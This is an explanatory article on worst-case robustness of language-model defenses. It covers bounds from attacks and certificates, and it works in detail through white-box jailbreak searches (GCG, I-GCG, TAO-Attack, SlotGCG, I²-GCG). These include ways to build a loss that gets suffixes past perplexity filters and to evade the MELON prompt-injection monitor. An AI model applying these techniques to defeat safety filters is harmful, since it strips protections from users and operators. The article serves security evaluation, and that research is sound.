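# Worst-case robustness of deterministic defenses for large language models under adaptive white-box attacks

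## What is worst-case robustness, and why can attacks only bound it from above?

The worst-case robustness of a language model is the share of harmful requests it would still refuse however an attacker changed the wording within stated limits. The idea comes from research on image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after changes a person would hardly notice. Researchers now apply it to chatbots and the safeguards around them. Nobody can compute the exact value for a modern model, but attacks give an upper bound and mathematical proofs sometimes give a lower bound.

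A large language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It builds a response by choosing one token after another. Safety training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to answer a harmful request anyway. People write some jailbreaks by hand, such as by wrapping the request in a story. Computer search finds others, including adversarial suffixes, which are short sequences of tokens, often nonsense to people, added to the end of a request.

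A defense adds something to the model to stop this. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) groups defenses by the stage at which they act. A filter can inspect the prompt before it reaches the model, extra safety instructions can sit next to the user's text, and a checker can read the response before it goes out. Developers can also train the model on known attacks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), attackers still succeed at a high rate and progress on worst-case robustness has been slow. The report also says that developers increasingly combine safety-trained models with input filters, output filters and other monitors. Evaluations should therefore measure the model and every part of its defense together, as a single system that turns an input into an output.

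A deterministic defense treats the same input the same way every time. For example, a perplexity filter scores how improbable a text is under a language model and blocks anything above a cut-off, which catches many nonsense suffixes. A randomized defense alters the input at random before the model reads it, so the same prompt may get different results on different tries. One version that Chen and colleagues tested replaces each token with a random one with probability 25%, then has another model repair the text.

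### What the attacker knows

No system withstands an attacker who can do anything, so a claim of robustness needs a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may change. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide from the image-classifier era to testing defenses, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) treat the threat model as part of the defense and point out that without one, nobody can show the claim to be false.

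In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model and the defense. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see the internals and may see only the output text. This difference can greatly affect how often an attack succeeds. Chen and colleagues put a perplexity filter in front of Vicuna-7B, a small open model, and tested it on 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test collection. They first searched for suffixes against the bare model and then sent them to the filtered one, which refused 98% of the time. When they ran the same kind of search through the filter and the model together, the filtered system refused none of the requests.

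An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs or tunes against the particular defense under test. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with MELON, which defends AI agents against instructions that a third party has planted in the data they read. MELON runs the agent a second time on a dummy task and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions in both runs. An automated search for attack prompts succeeded 76% of the time without any details of the defense. When given those details, the search found prompts that didn't trigger the malicious actions during the dummy task, and its success rate rose to 95%.

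White-box evaluations grant the attacker this much because they follow Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule in security engineering that a design should hold up even after everyone has learned how it works. Carlini and colleagues allow the defender a small secret, provided that the defender can easily replace it and the attacker cannot extract it by asking questions. Fresh random draws qualify, so a white-box attacker on a randomized defense knows how the swapping works but not which tokens the defense will swap next.

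### The definition

Take $n$ harmful requests $x_1, \dots, x_n$. Write $F$ for the defended system and $J$ for a judge that returns 1 if a response is safe and 0 if it is harmful. Let $D(x, x')$ be the distance between two inputs, here the number of tokens in which they differ, and let $d$ be the largest distance that the threat model permits. Then worst-case robustness is

$$W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i, \qquad w_i = \min_{x':\, D(x_i, x') \le d} J(F(x')).$$

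The minimum is over all inputs the attacker can reach from request $i$, so $w_i$ is 1 if every such input leaves the response safe and 0 otherwise. This also covers appended suffixes if we treat the request as ending in $d$ empty slots that the attacker may fill.

The neighborhood is too large for an attack to search completely. Chen and colleagues let their attacks append 20 tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the size they use in some of their calculations, there are about $10^{94}$ ways to fill 20 slots. Their full search examines at most 512 candidates at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 per request. Random sampling does not solve the problem either. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one in a billion inputs. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure, but an attacker who searches for one may find it quickly.

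The formula doesn't include the attacker's time. If one defense takes a second to break and another takes ten, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) counts them as equally robust. This limits what a company can learn from $W$. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a competition that found more than 60,000 exploits against 19 production AI systems, but also credits developers with significantly raising the effort needed to break a system. Worst-case robustness reflects whether exploits exist, but not how much effort they take.

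### The floor and the ceiling

Suppose an attack on request $i$ ends with a permitted input $a_i$. Let $m_i = J(F(a_i))$, which is 1 if the system held and 0 if it broke. Then $w_i \le m_i$, because $w_i$ is the minimum of $J(F(a))$ over all permitted inputs $a$, including $a_i$.

Now suppose that somebody has a certificate for request $i$, a proof that no permitted input can change the outcome. (The proofs available today for language models mostly rely on the averaging that a randomized defense makes possible.) Set $c_i = 1$ if there is such a proof and $c_i = 0$ if there is none. A valid proof forces $w_i = 1$, and where there is no proof, $c_i = 0$ cannot exceed anything. So $c_i \le w_i$. Averaging over all the requests gives

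$$\text{certified robustness} \;\le\; \text{worst-case robustness} \;\le\; \text{measured robustness}.$$

Measured robustness is the share of requests that the attack failed to break, and attack success rate is one minus that.

If $m_i = 0$, then $w_i = 0$, because the attack has found a harmful response within the budget. If $m_i = 1$, then $w_i$ may be 0 or 1, because the attacker may have stopped too early or used a poor method. Nasr and colleagues write that the most an evaluation can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken". On a selected subset of their scenarios and defenses, automated search succeeded 69% of the time. Human attackers, taken together, succeeded on all of them, including those where automated search failed.

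The chain also gives a way to check results. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), a study of image classifiers, compares certified accuracy with accuracy under a standard battery of attacks and confirms that certified accuracy is lower at every budget. If an attack had broken a certified input, either the proof or the test would have contained a mistake.

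The proof and the attack can be meaningfully compared only if they concern the same system, the same budget and the same definition of a safe response. Chen and colleagues' certificates apply to a safety detector that reads the prompt, but their attacks target the whole pipeline and its final response. The certificates also don't cover insertions or deletions of tokens. The two sets of figures therefore can't be read as the lower and upper ends of one interval.

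### When a success does not count

A successful attack shows that a defense fails on a request only if the attack stays within the limit the defense claims to withstand. An attack that changes 30 tokens does not disprove a claim of robustness to changes of up to 20, though the finding may still be useful to whoever runs the system.

The judge matters more, because its mistakes can invalidate the upper bound. Chen and colleagues use a judge that counts an attack as successful when the response contains none of ten fixed refusal phrases. If a harmful response happens to include one of these phrases, the judge marks it safe, and measured robustness comes out too high. The upper bound is then looser but still valid. If the model rambles harmlessly without using any of the phrases, the judge counts the attack as successful, and measured robustness can fall below the true worst case. It is then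 no longer an upper bound on safety, only on how often the system can keep producing a refusal phrase.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) give a formula for this in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. If the true attack success rate is $\alpha$, and the judge labels a fraction TPR of real successes and a fraction FPR of failures as successes, the expected measured rate is $\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$. In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right on 80% of the responses from each, but the measured rates are 60% and 46%.

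Randomness also complicates the definition. Chatbots usually pick their tokens with some randomness, so even a system with a deterministic defense can refuse a prompt once and comply with it the next time. If a prompt works with probability $p$ on each try, it works at least once in $K$ tries with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that a 1% chance becomes 98% over 392 tries, as many as one published attack used. Conversely, *The Great Pretender* (2026) shows that the success rate can drop sharply when a prompt has to succeed repeatedly instead of once. Chen and colleagues avoid the issue by switching off the model's own randomness, so that with a deterministic defense every input has exactly one response and "broken" has one meaning. Where randomness remains, the definition also needs a threshold for how probable a harmful response must be before it counts.

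### A second inequality, about attackers

Chen and colleagues also state another relation, which is easy to confuse with the chain above. They say that robustness to a fully informed attacker is a cautious estimate of robustness to a less informed one. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, if necessary by ignoring what they know, so under the same budget the best white-box attack breaks at least as many requests as the best black-box attack.

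For Vicuna-7B with the perplexity filter, the white-box score of 0% is an upper bound on worst-case robustness, which by that judge must therefore be 0% on those 50 requests. The score is also a lower bound on the filter's robustness to attackers who cannot see it, which was 98% against one such attack.

The upper bound follows from the definition and holds for any attack. The lower bound depends on the white-box attack being close to the best one possible, and sometimes it is far from it. Against the token-swapping defense on Vicuna-7B, measured robustness was 82% under the white-box suffix search but 16% under a black-box attack that places a few worked examples in the prompt, so 82% was far too high to serve as a cautious estimate. The comparison is not entirely fair, since the worked examples are not confined to a 20-token suffix, but Carlini and colleagues would still treat a result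 like this as a warning. When a less informed attack does better, they advise examining the inputs on which only that attack succeeded to find out why the more informed one failed.

### Several attacks, one ceiling

If two attacks give two ceilings, the lower one is valid, but a better one is available for free. Imagine 50 requests. Attack A breaks 30 of them and attack B breaks 35, and someone also holds certificates for 3 requests. Checked request by request, the results look like this:

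| Requests | Number | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Broken by both attacks | 21 | not robust |
| Broken by A only | 9 | not robust |
| Broken by B only | 14 | not robust |
| Unbroken, with a certificate | 3 | robust |
| Unbroken, no certificate | 3 | open |

Attack A failed on 20 of the 50 requests, so on its own it gives an upper bound of 40% on worst-case robustness. Attack B alone gives 30%. Together they broke 44 requests, which leaves 6 and lowers the bound to 12%. The certificates give a lower bound of 6%, so worst-case robustness lies between 6% and 12%, a gap of three requests.

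To combine attacks, one takes the minimum robustness over attacks for each request and then averages over requests, instead of averaging over requests for each attack and picking the lowest average. Carlini and colleagues recommend this order, though they note that the strongest single attack often comes very close to the combined result. With language models, the two results are often further apart. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran 36 settings of a black-box attack that teaches the model a made-up code and then asks the harmful question in it. On 100 requests to Llama-3.1-8B, the best setting broke 17% and all the settings together broke 43%. On Mistral-7B, the best setting broke 81% and all of them together broke 100%, which lowers the upper bound on robustness from 19% to 0%. They also tested an attack on Mistral-7B in which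 a second language model keeps rewriting the request, and its success rate rose from 69% to 88% when they pooled its three prompt templates.

Pooling collects the judge's errors along with the real breaks. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe responses, independently each time. Over 36 attempts, it would mark about 30% of perfectly robust requests as broken, and later correct judgments would not undo those errors because one success settles a request. People can catch the errors by reading the responses that count as successes, as Nasr and colleagues did for all of their attacks.

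## How does a strong white-box attack search for a prompt that breaks a defense?

An attack gives an upper bound on a defense's worst-case robustness, and the better the attack searches, the tighter the bound. The strongest white-box attacks on language models leave the harmful request unchanged, add a short run of tokens and change those tokens a few at a time, keeping the changes that make a compliant answer more probable. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known version, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). Many later attacks are modifications of GCG, and *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) still treats it as the representative attack of its kind.

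### A score to minimize

The judge in the definition of worst-case robustness returns only 1 or 0. Against a well-trained model, nearly every suffix fails at first, and the judge gives every failure the same score, even if some came much closer to working. The attacker needs a score that changes gradually to guide the search.

GCG gets one by fixing a target response, usually the opening words of a compliant answer, and measuring how much probability the model gives it. Write $q$ for the request, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_{20})$ for the suffix, $y^\star = (y^\star_1, \dots, y^\star_M)$ for the target and $\oplus$ for joining two sequences. The probability of the whole target is a product of $M$ probabilities, one for each token. The loss is the negative logarithm of that product:

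$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\sum_{m=1}^{M} \log p\left(y^\star_m \mid q \oplus s,\; y^\star_{1:m-1}\right).$$

Suppose the target has three tokens. With a poor suffix, the model gives the first token a probability of 0.0001 and the next two 0.8 and 0.9. The product is 0.000072 and the loss is 9.5. If a better suffix raises the first probability to 0.5 and leaves the others unchanged, the product is 0.36 and the loss falls to 1.0. Neither suffix necessarily breaks the model, but the search can build on the second because its loss is lower.

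Zou and colleagues search for a suffix that makes the model begin its answer by agreeing to the request and restating it. They expect a model that has begun to comply to continue. Targeting a complete harmful answer would make the problem needlessly hard, because it would demand one exact text when many different answers would serve the attacker. Targeting only the first word would be too loose, because a suffix could elicit that word by changing the subject to something harmless.

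The loss only approximates the judge's verdict, because a model can produce the target opening and then refuse, or comply without producing that opening. Much of the work since 2023 has tried to reduce this mismatch.

The attacker tries to find the suffix with the smallest loss. For Llama-3, an open model from Meta with a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, 20 positions allow roughly $10^{102}$ suffixes. An attack that scores 512 candidates at each of 100 steps tests 51,200 of them, or about one in $10^{97}$. It can succeed only by moving repeatedly from one suffix to a similar one with a slightly smaller loss.

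### How GCG takes a step

The obvious way to improve a suffix is to try every change to a single token and keep the best. With 20 positions and 128,000 tokens, there are about 2.6 million such changes. Chen and colleagues report timings for Llama-3 that work out to about 13 milliseconds per candidate, so one such step would take around nine hours.

GCG shortens the job with a gradient, which measures how the loss responds to very small changes in the input. Tokens can't change by small amounts, but the model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the gradient is defined there. If the token now at position $i$ has embedding $e_i$ and a possible replacement $v$ has embedding $e_v$, then

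$$\mathcal{L}(\text{with } v) \approx \mathcal{L}(\text{now}) + \nabla_{e_i}\mathcal{L} \cdot (e_v - e_i).$$

One backward pass through the model gives this estimate for every token at every position. The estimate extends a straight line from the current token, and the replacement may be far away, so it is often wrong. GCG therefore uses it only to draw up a shortlist. Each step goes as follows:

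1. Estimate the change in loss for every replacement at each of the 20 positions.
2. At each position, keep the 256 tokens with the largest predicted drop, which leaves 5,120 possible swaps.
3. Draw 512 candidates at random, each of which makes one swap.
4. Run the model on all 512 and compute their exact losses.
5. Adopt the candidate with the lowest loss.

Zou and colleagues repeat this for 500 steps. The method takes the best of the 512 candidates even if it is worse than the current suffix, so the loss can go up between steps.

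An earlier method, AutoPrompt, also combined a gradient shortlist with exact checks, but at each step it tried replacements at only one position, chosen in advance. GCG considers all positions. With the same number of candidates per step, this made a large difference on Zou and colleagues' hardest task, forcing a model to output an exact harmful string. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, an older Meta model, GCG succeeded on 57% of strings and AutoPrompt on 3%. Two other methods, which search over a continuous approximation of the tokens, succeeded on none. When any compliant response counted as success, the gap on the same model was smaller, with GCG breaking 56% of requests and AutoPrompt 45%.

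### What I-GCG changed

The 56% result made Llama-2 look moderately robust. *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Jia, Pang and colleagues, 2024) showed that most of this apparent robustness came from weaknesses in the search. Its attack, I-GCG, makes three changes.

One change adds a clause to the target in which the model describes its own output as harmful. Without this clause, a suffix could get the model to write the target opening and then refuse in the next sentence. The proposed explanation is that a bare agreement gives the model too little guidance about what should follow.

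GCG changes one token at each step, while I-GCG can change several. I-GCG scores the single-token candidates as GCG does, then merges the best seven into new candidates. The first contains the best swap, the second contains the best two, and so on up to all seven. I-GCG runs the model seven more times to score these merged candidates and keeps the one with the lowest loss, so the number of tokens changed can vary from step to step.

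The last change is to the starting point. GCG begins each request from the same uninformative suffix. Jia and colleagues use a warm start instead. They first attack a request where the model is easy to jailbreak, then use the resulting suffix as the starting point for harder requests.

They tested each change separately on Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 50 requests from AdvBench:

| Attack | Success rate | Average steps |
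|---|---|---|
| GCG | 54% | 510 |
| GCG with the new target | 82% | 955 |
| GCG with merged swaps | 72% | 418 |
| GCG with a warm start | 68% | 64 |
| I-GCG (all three) | 100% | 55 |

The new target raised success the most but nearly doubled the number of steps, since the longer target is harder to reach. The warm start reduced the number of steps the most. Together, the changes to the attack lowered the upper bound on Llama-2's worst-case robustness on these requests from 46% to 0%. People also checked the responses that an automatic judge had labeled harmful, so mislabeled responses are unlikely to explain the drop.

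### What the 2026 attacks add

I-GCG had already reached 100% success on the usual small models, so that test could no longer distinguish it from a better attack. *TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) made the test harder by starting every request from the same fixed suffix. Even with up to 1,000 steps per request, I-GCG's success on Llama-2-7B-Chat fell to 68%, which suggests that it had relied considerably on its warm start. TAO-Attack reached 92% under the same conditions and needed 305 steps on average, compared with 604 for I-GCG.

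TAO-Attack changes the loss in two stages. The attacker first collects a few refusals $r$ that the model gives to the request with random suffixes attached. The first-stage loss rewards the target opening and penalizes a refusal straight after it:

$$\mathcal{L}_1(s) = -\log p(y^\star \mid q \oplus s) + \alpha \log p(r \mid q \oplus s \oplus y^\star),$$

with $\alpha = 0.2$. Once the model produces the opening, a second loss takes over and penalizes whatever the model currently writes next. The attacker doesn't know in advance what a harmful answer would look like, but can push the model away from a harmless one until it writes something else. If refusals reappear for three steps in a row, the attack returns to the first loss.

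TAO-Attack also changes how replacement tokens are picked. GCG scores a replacement by its distance from the current token and how well it lines up with the direction that lowers the loss, so a distant token can score well despite poor alignment. Suppose the gradient has length 1. Replacement A is 10 units away and has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the best direction, so its predicted drop in loss is 3.0. Replacement B is 2 units away with a similarity of 0.9, so its predicted drop is 1.8. GCG ranks A higher. But this estimate is linear, and its error can grow with the square of the distance. If the error can be as large as 0.05 times the squared distance, it could reach 5.0 for A but only 0.2 for B, so only B is sure to lower the loss. TAO-Attack first keeps the 256 replacements that line up best with that direction, then favors larger steps among them.

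In Xu and colleagues' test of the separate parts, the better token choice raised success from 55% to 65%, and replacing I-GCG's style of target with the refusal penalty then raised it to 100%. They conclude that getting a model to admit harm works against its safety training and is not an effective target. Jia and colleagues, however, had found that this kind of target raised success from 54% to 82%. The settings differ, and Xu and colleagues must have used a number of requests other than 50 in this test, since 55% of 50 is not a whole number. Neither result shows which target an evaluator should use on a new model, so trying both is safer.

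Jeong, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *SlotGCG*, question the habit of putting the extra tokens at the end of the request. In a pilot study on Llama-2-7B-Chat, they inserted five tokens at each possible place in 50 requests, one place at a time, and ran 100 steps of GCG. The end never gave the lowest loss. Running a full search at every place would be far too slow, so SlotGCG chooses places using attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. It inserts a trial token at every place, runs the model once, and measures the attention from the tokens after the user's message to each trial token. Places that receive more attention get more of the 20 adversarial tokens, and GCG then runs as usual. Choosing the places takes about 200 milliseconds.

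Across six models, this raised GCG's average success rate from 66.7% to 80.0% and cut the average number of steps from 73 to 29. Nearly all the gain came from the three Llama models. The success rate did not change on Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5.

SlotGCG also changes the threat model. It keeps the 20-token budget but lets the attacker insert tokens inside the request, so a successful attack does not refute a claim of robustness only to suffixes. For a defender concerned with any short insertion, the wider search gives the more relevant bound.

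None of these improvements helped against a perplexity filter. Jeong and colleagues tried four GCG-style attacks with and without their method, and all eight combinations had a success rate of 0%. The loss in these attacks covers only the model's response, not the filter. A better optimizer can find suffixes that break the model more reliably, but they are still gibberish, so the filter catches them.

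### Searching through the whole defended system

Chen and colleagues built I²-GCG to address this and several less obvious problems. They say it is not a wholly new optimizer. They started from I-GCG and mostly changed what the search measures.

The most important is the end-to-end loss. The search scores each candidate on the complete defended system and not on the bare model. With a safety prompt, this is simple, since the prompt becomes part of the text that the model reads during the search. Filters need more care. A filter with a hard cut-off gives the same stock refusal to a prompt just above the cut-off and to one far above it, so the response alone doesn't show the search which way to go. One general remedy is to add a penalty to the loss that grows as the prompt moves further past the cut-off:

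$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}(s) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{model}}(s) + \lambda \max(0,\; \text{perplexity}(s) - c),$$

where $c$ is the cut-off and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The search then looks for suffixes that pass the filter and also change the model's response. Chen and colleagues found it less important whether the attacker writes separate losses for the components or treats the pipeline as one function, as long as every component is included.

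### Token consistency

The search works with tokens, but the attacker has to submit the suffix as text. The system's tokenizer then splits that text into tokens again, and these may not be the tokens the search scored.

A toy tokenizer reads text from left to right and always takes the longest matching piece in its vocabulary, which contains *sun*, *flower*, *sunflower*, *car*, *cart*, *tin*, *in*, *moon* and *tree*.

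| Tokens the search scored | Text the attacker sends | Tokens the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| sun + flower | sunflower | sunflower |
| car + tin | cartin | cart + in |
| moon + tree | moontree | moon + tree |

In the first row, two tokens merge into one, so every later token moves up one position. In the second, the count stays the same but both tokens change. Only the third pair is unchanged. The search may have found that *car + tin* gives an excellent loss, but the model never receives that sequence, and the loss for *cart + in* could be anything. Real tokenizers follow more complicated rules, with the same effect. Adversarial suffixes are especially prone to this because they combine pieces that rarely appear together in normal writing.

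Tokenization can also change at the edges of the suffix, where its first token may merge with the end of the request and its last with whatever the chat format adds. It can change between the prompt and the target response too. To save time, a search usually attaches the target to the prompt and scores all the target tokens in one pass, while at test time the model receives only the prompt and generates its response token by token. If the program attaches the target as text and tokenizes the whole string together, the end of the prompt may split into different tokens than it does at test time.

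Token consistency means that the tokens scored during the search are exactly those the model receives at test time. One way to enforce it is to convert each candidate to text, tokenize it again and discard it if any tokens have changed. Chen and colleagues say that the idea is simple but needed careful work for every model, defense and input format, and they built the prompts separately for each model. They say that token mismatches kept earlier white-box attacks from measuring robustness properly. A mismatch makes an attack weaker than it appears, because the attacker tunes one input and submits another. An evaluator can detect this by recomputing the loss on the final text and checking whether it is much higher than the loss in the search.

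### Random swaps, warm starts and more steps

I²-GCG also drops the gradient. Like GCG, it changes one position in each of 512 candidates and keeps the best, but it draws the replacement tokens from the whole vocabulary instead of a shortlist. This avoids the backward pass and also helps with filters and other components that have no useful gradient. Attackers often handle such components by substituting a smooth approximation when they compute the gradient. Chen and colleagues advise against relying on this approximation, and I²-GCG doesn't need it because it only compares scores.

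Random drawing tries only 512 of about 2.6 million possible swaps at each step, or 0.02%. The shortlist has a drawback too, since it excludes 127,744 of the 128,000 tokens at each position based on a rough estimate. If good replacements are fairly common and the estimate is poor, the shortlist can exclude more of them than it keeps.

The attack uses warm starts more extensively than I-GCG does. It takes the 50 requests in a fixed order and starts each search from the suffix that the previous one ended with. Only the first search starts from a fixed placeholder. This is legitimate for an upper bound, but a budget stated per request leaves out the earlier searches. For example, the search on the fortieth request tries 51,200 candidates, but its starting suffix comes from 39 earlier searches that tried about 2 million candidates in total.

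The full attack decides when to stop by checking the complete response, because some responses begin by complying and later turn into a refusal. It runs for up to 500 steps with 512 candidates each, the same limit Zou and colleagues used in 2023, so extra computation doesn't explain why it does better.

### What happens when one part is missing

Chen and colleagues tested how much each part of the attack contributes by removing one part at a time. They attacked Llama-3-8B-Instruct behind a perplexity filter, using the same 50 AdvBench requests with each of three random seeds, for 150 attempts per version. The reference attack used every part and ran for 100 steps. In the table, a gap is the difference from the reference in percentage points, with a 95% interval, and the last column is the robustness an evaluator using that version would have reported.

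| Version of the attack | Steps | Success rate | Gap | Measured robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 100 | 88.0% | | 12.0% |
| Without end-to-end loss | 100 | 8.0% | −80.0 (−86.7 to −72.7) | 92.0% |
| Without token consistency | 100 | 9.3% | −78.7 (−86.7 to −70.0) | 90.7% |
| With gradient shortlist restored | 100 | 42.7% | −45.3 (−53.3 to −36.7) | 57.3% |
| Without warm starts | 100 | 36.0% | −52.0 (−61.3 to −42.7) | 64.0% |
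| Full attack | up to 500 | 99.3% | | 0.7% |

Every row uses the same model, filter and requests. An evaluator who left the filter out of the loss would have reported 92% robustness, and one who made a tokenization mistake would have reported almost as much. Both figures are valid upper bounds under the judge that Chen and colleagues use, but they are far too high to be useful as estimates, because the full attack broke 149 of the 150 cases. The tokenization mistake is more worrying because a reader can spot a missing filter in the description of the attack, whereas a token mismatch is a bug that may appear nowhere in the paper.

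The gaps add up to 256 points, far more than the 88 that can be lost, because the parts depend on one another. The table therefore cannot be used to divide the credit between them. A warm start helps little if the inherited suffix is tokenized differently when the attacker sends it, and a loss that covers the filter helps little if it is computed on the wrong text.

The gradient result is the most surprising, since GCG is known for using them, but the test was too limited to show that gradients are useless. Chen and colleagues restored GCG's plain ranking, which has the weakness that TAO-Attack was designed to fix, and tested it for only 100 steps against one filter. They also note that the versions used different amounts of computation. The result does show that a gradient-based attack can stall for reasons unrelated to the strength of the defense.

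Even with all its components, the reference attack failed to break 18 of the 150 cases after 100 steps, while the full attack failed on only one. Chen and colleagues report the full attack separately because it runs for more steps and uses a different stopping rule, so the 11-point improvement can't be attributed to the extra steps alone.

### Cost and limits of the test

The reference attack took an average of 662.6 seconds (about 11 minutes) per request on an Nvidia H800 data-center chip, which comes to about 28 hours for all 150 cases. If the other four 100-step versions took as long, the comparison needed nearly six days of computing, and running all five for 500 steps would have taken about 29 days. Chen and colleagues chose the shorter runs because the longer ones required too much computation.

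Other white-box attacks take a similar amount of time. On a comparable chip, Xu and colleagues measured 5.7 seconds per step for I-GCG and 6.1 to 7.1 seconds for TAO-Attack, whose loss takes more work to compute. At the average number of steps each needed on Llama-2, that is about 57 minutes per request for I-GCG and 31 to 36 minutes for TAO-Attack, which needs fewer steps. These are small models, though, and scoring a candidate takes more compute with a larger model and with each filter or checker in the pipeline.

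Three seeds are too few to estimate reliably how much results vary between runs. Warm starts make this harder because they link the 50 requests within a run. If a run finds a good suffix early, it can reuse that suffix on later requests, while a run that doesn't may keep failing for longer. The 95% intervals come from resampling requests, so they mainly reflect differences between requests and may understate the variation between seeds. The gaps of about 80 points are large enough to hold despite this, but the order of the two middle results, 42.7% and 36.0%, may not hold.

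The test also covers a single model and a single defense, and the importance of each part probably depends on both. A perplexity filter targets the kind of text that suffix searches produce, so leaving it out of the loss should weaken the attack more than leaving out, for example, a short safety prompt. The extra parts can also improve the attack less on a weaker model, where plain GCG may already succeed on most requests. In tests by Jia and colleagues, it succeeded on 98% of requests to an undefended Vicuna-7B. Chen and colleagues ran the full attack on other defenses and models but did not repeat the part-by-part comparison there. Their judge looks for refusal phrases, so some responses counted as successes in the table may not have been harmful.

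## How much robustness did the tested deterministic defenses keep?

The tested defenses kept almost no robustness against an attacker who knew the defense. Chen and colleagues ran their full attack on four defenses, each protecting three small open models (Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct). Every test used the same 50 harmful requests from AdvBench and let the attacker append a 20-token suffix. The attack succeeded on all 50 requests in eleven of the twelve model-defense pairs, and on 49 in the other. When the attacker instead searched for suffixes on the undefended model and then tried them against the defense, eleven of the twelve pairs refused at least 86% of the requests.

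### The four defenses

The perplexity filter, or PPL, blocks prompts that a language model finds improbable. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, proposed it because GCG suffixes look nothing like ordinary writing. For a prompt $x$ with $t$ tokens, perplexity is

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right),$$

where $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability that the scoring model gives to token $i$ after reading the tokens before it. If every token has a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20.

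A 10-token request whose tokens each have a probability of 1 in 20, followed by a 20-token nonsense suffix whose tokens each have a probability of 1 in 5,000, has a perplexity of $20^{1/3} \times 5000^{2/3}$, or about 794. Alon and Kamfonas tried perplexity cut-offs of 400 and 1,000, and a filter would block this prompt at the first and let it through at the second. They scored prompts with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Nearly 90% of their GCG prompts scored above 1,000, and all the ones they considered real attacks scored above 200.

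A low perplexity cut-off would catch more attacks but also block harmless users. Alon and Kamfonas found that some of roughly 175,000 ordinary prompts had a perplexity ten times that of the attacks. These were often short phrases, or contained code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English. They therefore trained a classifier on perplexity and prompt length. It caught 355 of 359 machine-made attacks in the test set but none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks. They conceded that perplexity would not help against an attack that produces text as predictable as human writing.

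*Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (Wei, Wang and Wang, 2023) introduced in-context defense (ICD), which puts a few examples before the user's message, each showing a harmful request followed by a refusal. Language models tend to continue the patterns in their prompt, so the examples make a refusal more likely. The paper also uses this method as an attack, ICA, with examples that show compliance instead of refusal.

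The self-reminder is simpler. It surrounds the user's request with instructions telling the model to answer responsibly and not to produce harmful content.

*Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning* (Mo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces prompt adversarial tuning (PAT), which also adds text to the prompt but finds that text by search. The search alternates between updating an adversarial string so that the model complies with harmful requests and updating a defensive prefix so that the model refuses them anyway. This resembles adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacks against it, but PAT changes only the prefix and keeps the model's weights fixed. The operator then attaches the finished prefix to every user prompt.

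Chen and colleagues kept the original settings of these defenses. A common worry about studies that break other people's defenses is that they re-implement them poorly, but Zeming Wei, who helped design the attack, also helped design ICD and PAT.

### The scores

The table gives measured robustness on the 50 requests. The first score column gives the white-box result for I²-GCG. The next gives the result when I²-GCG searched on the bare model and the evaluator then sent the finished suffixes to the defended system. The last gives the lowest score across six attacks run this second way.

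| Model | Defense | White-box I²-GCG | Black-box I²-GCG | Lowest of six black-box attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | PPL | 0% | 98% | 24% |
| Vicuna-7B | ICD | 0% | 96% | 70% |
| Vicuna-7B | Self-reminder | 0% | 86% | 26% |
| Vicuna-7B | PAT | 0% | 86% | 82% |
| Llama-2-7B | PPL | 0% | 70% | 46% |
| Llama-2-7B | ICD | 0% | 94% | 94% |
| Llama-2-7B | Self-reminder | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-2-7B | PAT | 2% | 98% | 94% |
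| Llama-3-8B | PPL | 0% | 100% | 82% |
| Llama-3-8B | ICD | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | Self-reminder | 0% | 98% | 90% |
| Llama-3-8B | PAT | 0% | 100% | 96% |

Across the twelve rows, the defended systems refused 563 of 600 times when the attack search left out the defense and 1 of 600 times when it included the defense. With no defense, all three models had 0% robustness against I²-GCG. Meta had safety-trained both Llama models, so their undefended scores also measure the robustness of safety training alone.

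The other five black-box attacks are GCG, I-GCG, MAC (a version of GCG with momentum), AutoDAN (which evolves readable prompts), and ICA. Chen and colleagues cut ICA to five examples and AutoDAN to 100 steps because of memory limits, so the results for those two may slightly overstate the defenses' robustness.

### What changes between the two experiments

Both I²-GCG columns use the same requests, judge and 20-token budget. They differ only in the search, which scores candidates on the bare model in the black-box runs and on the whole defended system in the white-box runs.

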